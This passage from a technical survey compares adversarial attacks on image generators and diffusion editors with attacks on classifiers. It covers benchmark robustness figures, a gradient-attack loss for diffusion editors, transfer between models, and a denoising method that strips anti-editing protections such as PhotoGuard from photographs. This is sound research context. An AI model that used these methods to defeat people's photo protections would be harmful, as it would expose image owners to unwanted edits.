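A generative model's output varies with the random seed, which favours whoever can try again. Suppose a photograph's owner alters it to prevent edits, the alteration spoils 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. Someone who tries 20 seeds then has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of getting at least one good edit. Likewise, an attacker who wants one offensive picture to appear on a website has an 88% chance of success after 20 independent attempts with an input that works 10% of the time.

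Researchers can also estimate the rate more precisely with more outputs. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from ten pictures has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 pictures.

This difference disappears when the attacker controls the randomness. A GAN usually produces the same image from the same code, and a diffusion model with fixed starting noise can be nearly as predictable. Some classifiers also use randomness as a defence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of attacks on classifiers, includes defences that randomly resize the image or switch off random parts of the network. Attacks on those classifiers also succeed only some of the time.

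### Who is harmed

When a classifier fails, it is usually easy to see who is harmed. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, made computer vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and caused people wearing glasses to be misidentified in high-security settings. In these cases, the attacker controls the camera's input and someone else relies on the classifier's output.

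The user of a generative model normally both supplies the input and receives the output, so most of the attacks in the table require a person besides the user, such as the receiver of a compressed picture or another visitor to the website.

Searching for starting noise that produces bad outputs has no obvious victim. When someone alters a photograph to make a model's edits fail, the person affected is the one who meant to do harm with the edit.

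For this reason, success rates are a poor way to rank the risks. Bad starting noise has the highest success rate in the table, but a latent code that worked far less often would be a greater risk to a website.

### Robustness under the same limits

Researchers have standard measurements for classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to resist attacks. The ranking uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

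| Collection | Largest change per pixel value | Average robust model, under attack | Most robust model, under attack | Most robust model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 53.4 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 32.1 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 46.7 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |

Even the most robust ImageNet model in the ranking misclassifies 38% of pictures under attack and 21% without one, so the attack adds about 17 percentage points. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the best classifiers may be somewhat better now.

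Robust classifiers are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. On average, they scored 7.6 points lower on CIFAR10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Most attempts to harden autoencoders likewise made their reconstructions worse.

Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, compared latent diffusion models with diffusion models that work directly on pixels in image editing. They used the same limits of 4/255 and 8/255, as well as PhotoGuard's limit of 16/255. The table gives the LPIPS difference between the edits and, apparently, the original pictures.

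| Model | Works on | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent code | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent code | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| DiT | Latent code | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| DeepFloyd, first stage | Pixels | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DeepFloyd, second stage | Pixels | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

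At the two limits used for classifiers, the attacks damaged all three latent models but barely affected the pixel models. The pixel models' resistance is surprising because, unlike the classifiers in RobustBench, they had no special training against attacks.

Xue and Chen attribute the vulnerability of latent diffusion models to the encoder. They cite measurements in which a change to the picture became as much as ten times larger in the latent code. A pixel model has no encoder, and it has learned to remove random noise of many strengths, which may mask a small perturbation. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) instead found that the denoising network was the most vulnerable part, especially its ResNet blocks. The comparison with pixel models supports the encoder explanation, since they have denoising networks too, but the models also differ in size and training.

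These results don't show whether image editors are more or less robust than classifiers, because an LPIPS score of 0.46 can't be converted into a percentage of correct labels. The steady rise in LPIPS also doesn't prove that each edit gets worse gradually, since an average over many pictures can rise smoothly even if each edit fails suddenly at its own limit. Tabacof and colleagues did attack both kinds of model with the same procedure and plotted each pair of pictures separately, but their networks were tiny.

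A model can also be robust to changes in one input but not in another. Altered photographs had little effect on DeepFloyd, but Liu and colleagues' search for bad starting noise produced a real failure in 75% of attempts.

### The same search with a different loss

Much of the technique is the same for both kinds of model. An attacker who knows the parameters can use projected gradient descent on either one and only has to replace the loss:

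```
repeat:              x  ←  clip( x + η · sign(∇_x L),  x_original − δ,  x_original + δ )

classifier:          L  =  −log( probability of the correct label )
diffusion editor:    L  =  ‖ ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε ‖²
```

Here η is the step size, δ is the limit on each pixel value, and z_t is the photograph's latent code after the program adds noise ε. Raising the first loss makes the correct label less likely, while raising the second makes the editor worse at estimating the noise. The second loss depends on random choices of t and ε, so the attacker has to average over many samples or accept a rough gradient at each step.

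Gradients aren't essential in either case, as the searches by Reznik and colleagues and in T2VAttack show.

### Transfer between models

An attack built on one model sometimes works on another, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this with classifiers. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that if a smooth generator produces the data, there is an upper limit on how robust any classifier can be, and some perturbations transfer between classifiers with low error rates.

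A simple case shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose a generator produces lions for half of all codes and race cars for the other half, with a flat boundary through the centre. The average distance from a random code to the boundary is 0.8, however many entries the code has, while a typical code with 128 entries has a length of 11.3. A short step therefore turns most lions into race cars. If the generator is smooth, that step changes the picture only slightly, so even an accurate classifier must switch labels after a small change to the picture. A flat boundary is the best case for the classifier, because any other equal division puts codes closer to the boundary on average.

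The same smoothness helps a generator resist attacks, as in Barrett and colleagues' guarantee for VAEs.

The same perturbation can fool different accurate classifiers, presumably because their decision boundaries have to be in similar places. Two separately trained GANs don't have to map latent codes to similar images, so a code that produces a shoe in one may produce an ordinary face in the other. Attacks through photographs and prompts are more likely to transfer between models, because different models take the same kind of input.

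Evidence on whether these attacks transfer between diffusion models is mixed. The 2023 study of latent diffusion models found that altered pictures transferred well from one prompt to another and from Stable Diffusion 1 to version 2, but poorly from version 2 to version 1. The researchers conclude that version 2 is more vulnerable and inherited the defects of version 1, though one pair of models is weak evidence of inheritance. Protections designed on open editors had little or no effect on the commercial editors of 2026.

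### Defences and informed opponents

Researchers who defend classifiers have learned to distrust early successes. Wiyatno and colleagues report that a new attack defeated defensive distillation, once the leading defence, within a year. Several defences were accepted at a major conference in 2018 and failed shortly afterwards. They relied on gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from the attacker without making the classifier more robust.

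Even the choice between two strong attacks affects the results. For the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used, accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under a 100-step gradient attack with the same limit.

Generative models can mask gradients unintentionally, as Ramanaik and colleagues found with autoencoders. Masked gradients might also hide weaknesses in the pixel diffusion models. Xue and Chen tested these models with existing attacks and with one that traces the gradient through the whole editing process, but an attack designed for pixel models might do better.

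When a photograph is protected, the informed opponent is the person who wants to edit it, and that person acts after the protection has been added. Xue and Chen removed the protection by adding a little noise to the photograph and then denoising it with DeepFloyd. They measured the FID between the edits and a set of clean pictures, where higher is worse. The FID was 166 for unprotected photographs, 297 for photographs protected with AdvDM, and 161 for the protected photographs after denoising.

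PhotoGuard raised the score to 375. JPEG compression lowered it only to 359, but an earlier cleaning method that uses a diffusion model lowered it to 220. Testing with compression alone would have made the protection look durable. A classifier's developer can retrain it when a better attack appears, but a photograph's owner can't update the protection on copies already online.
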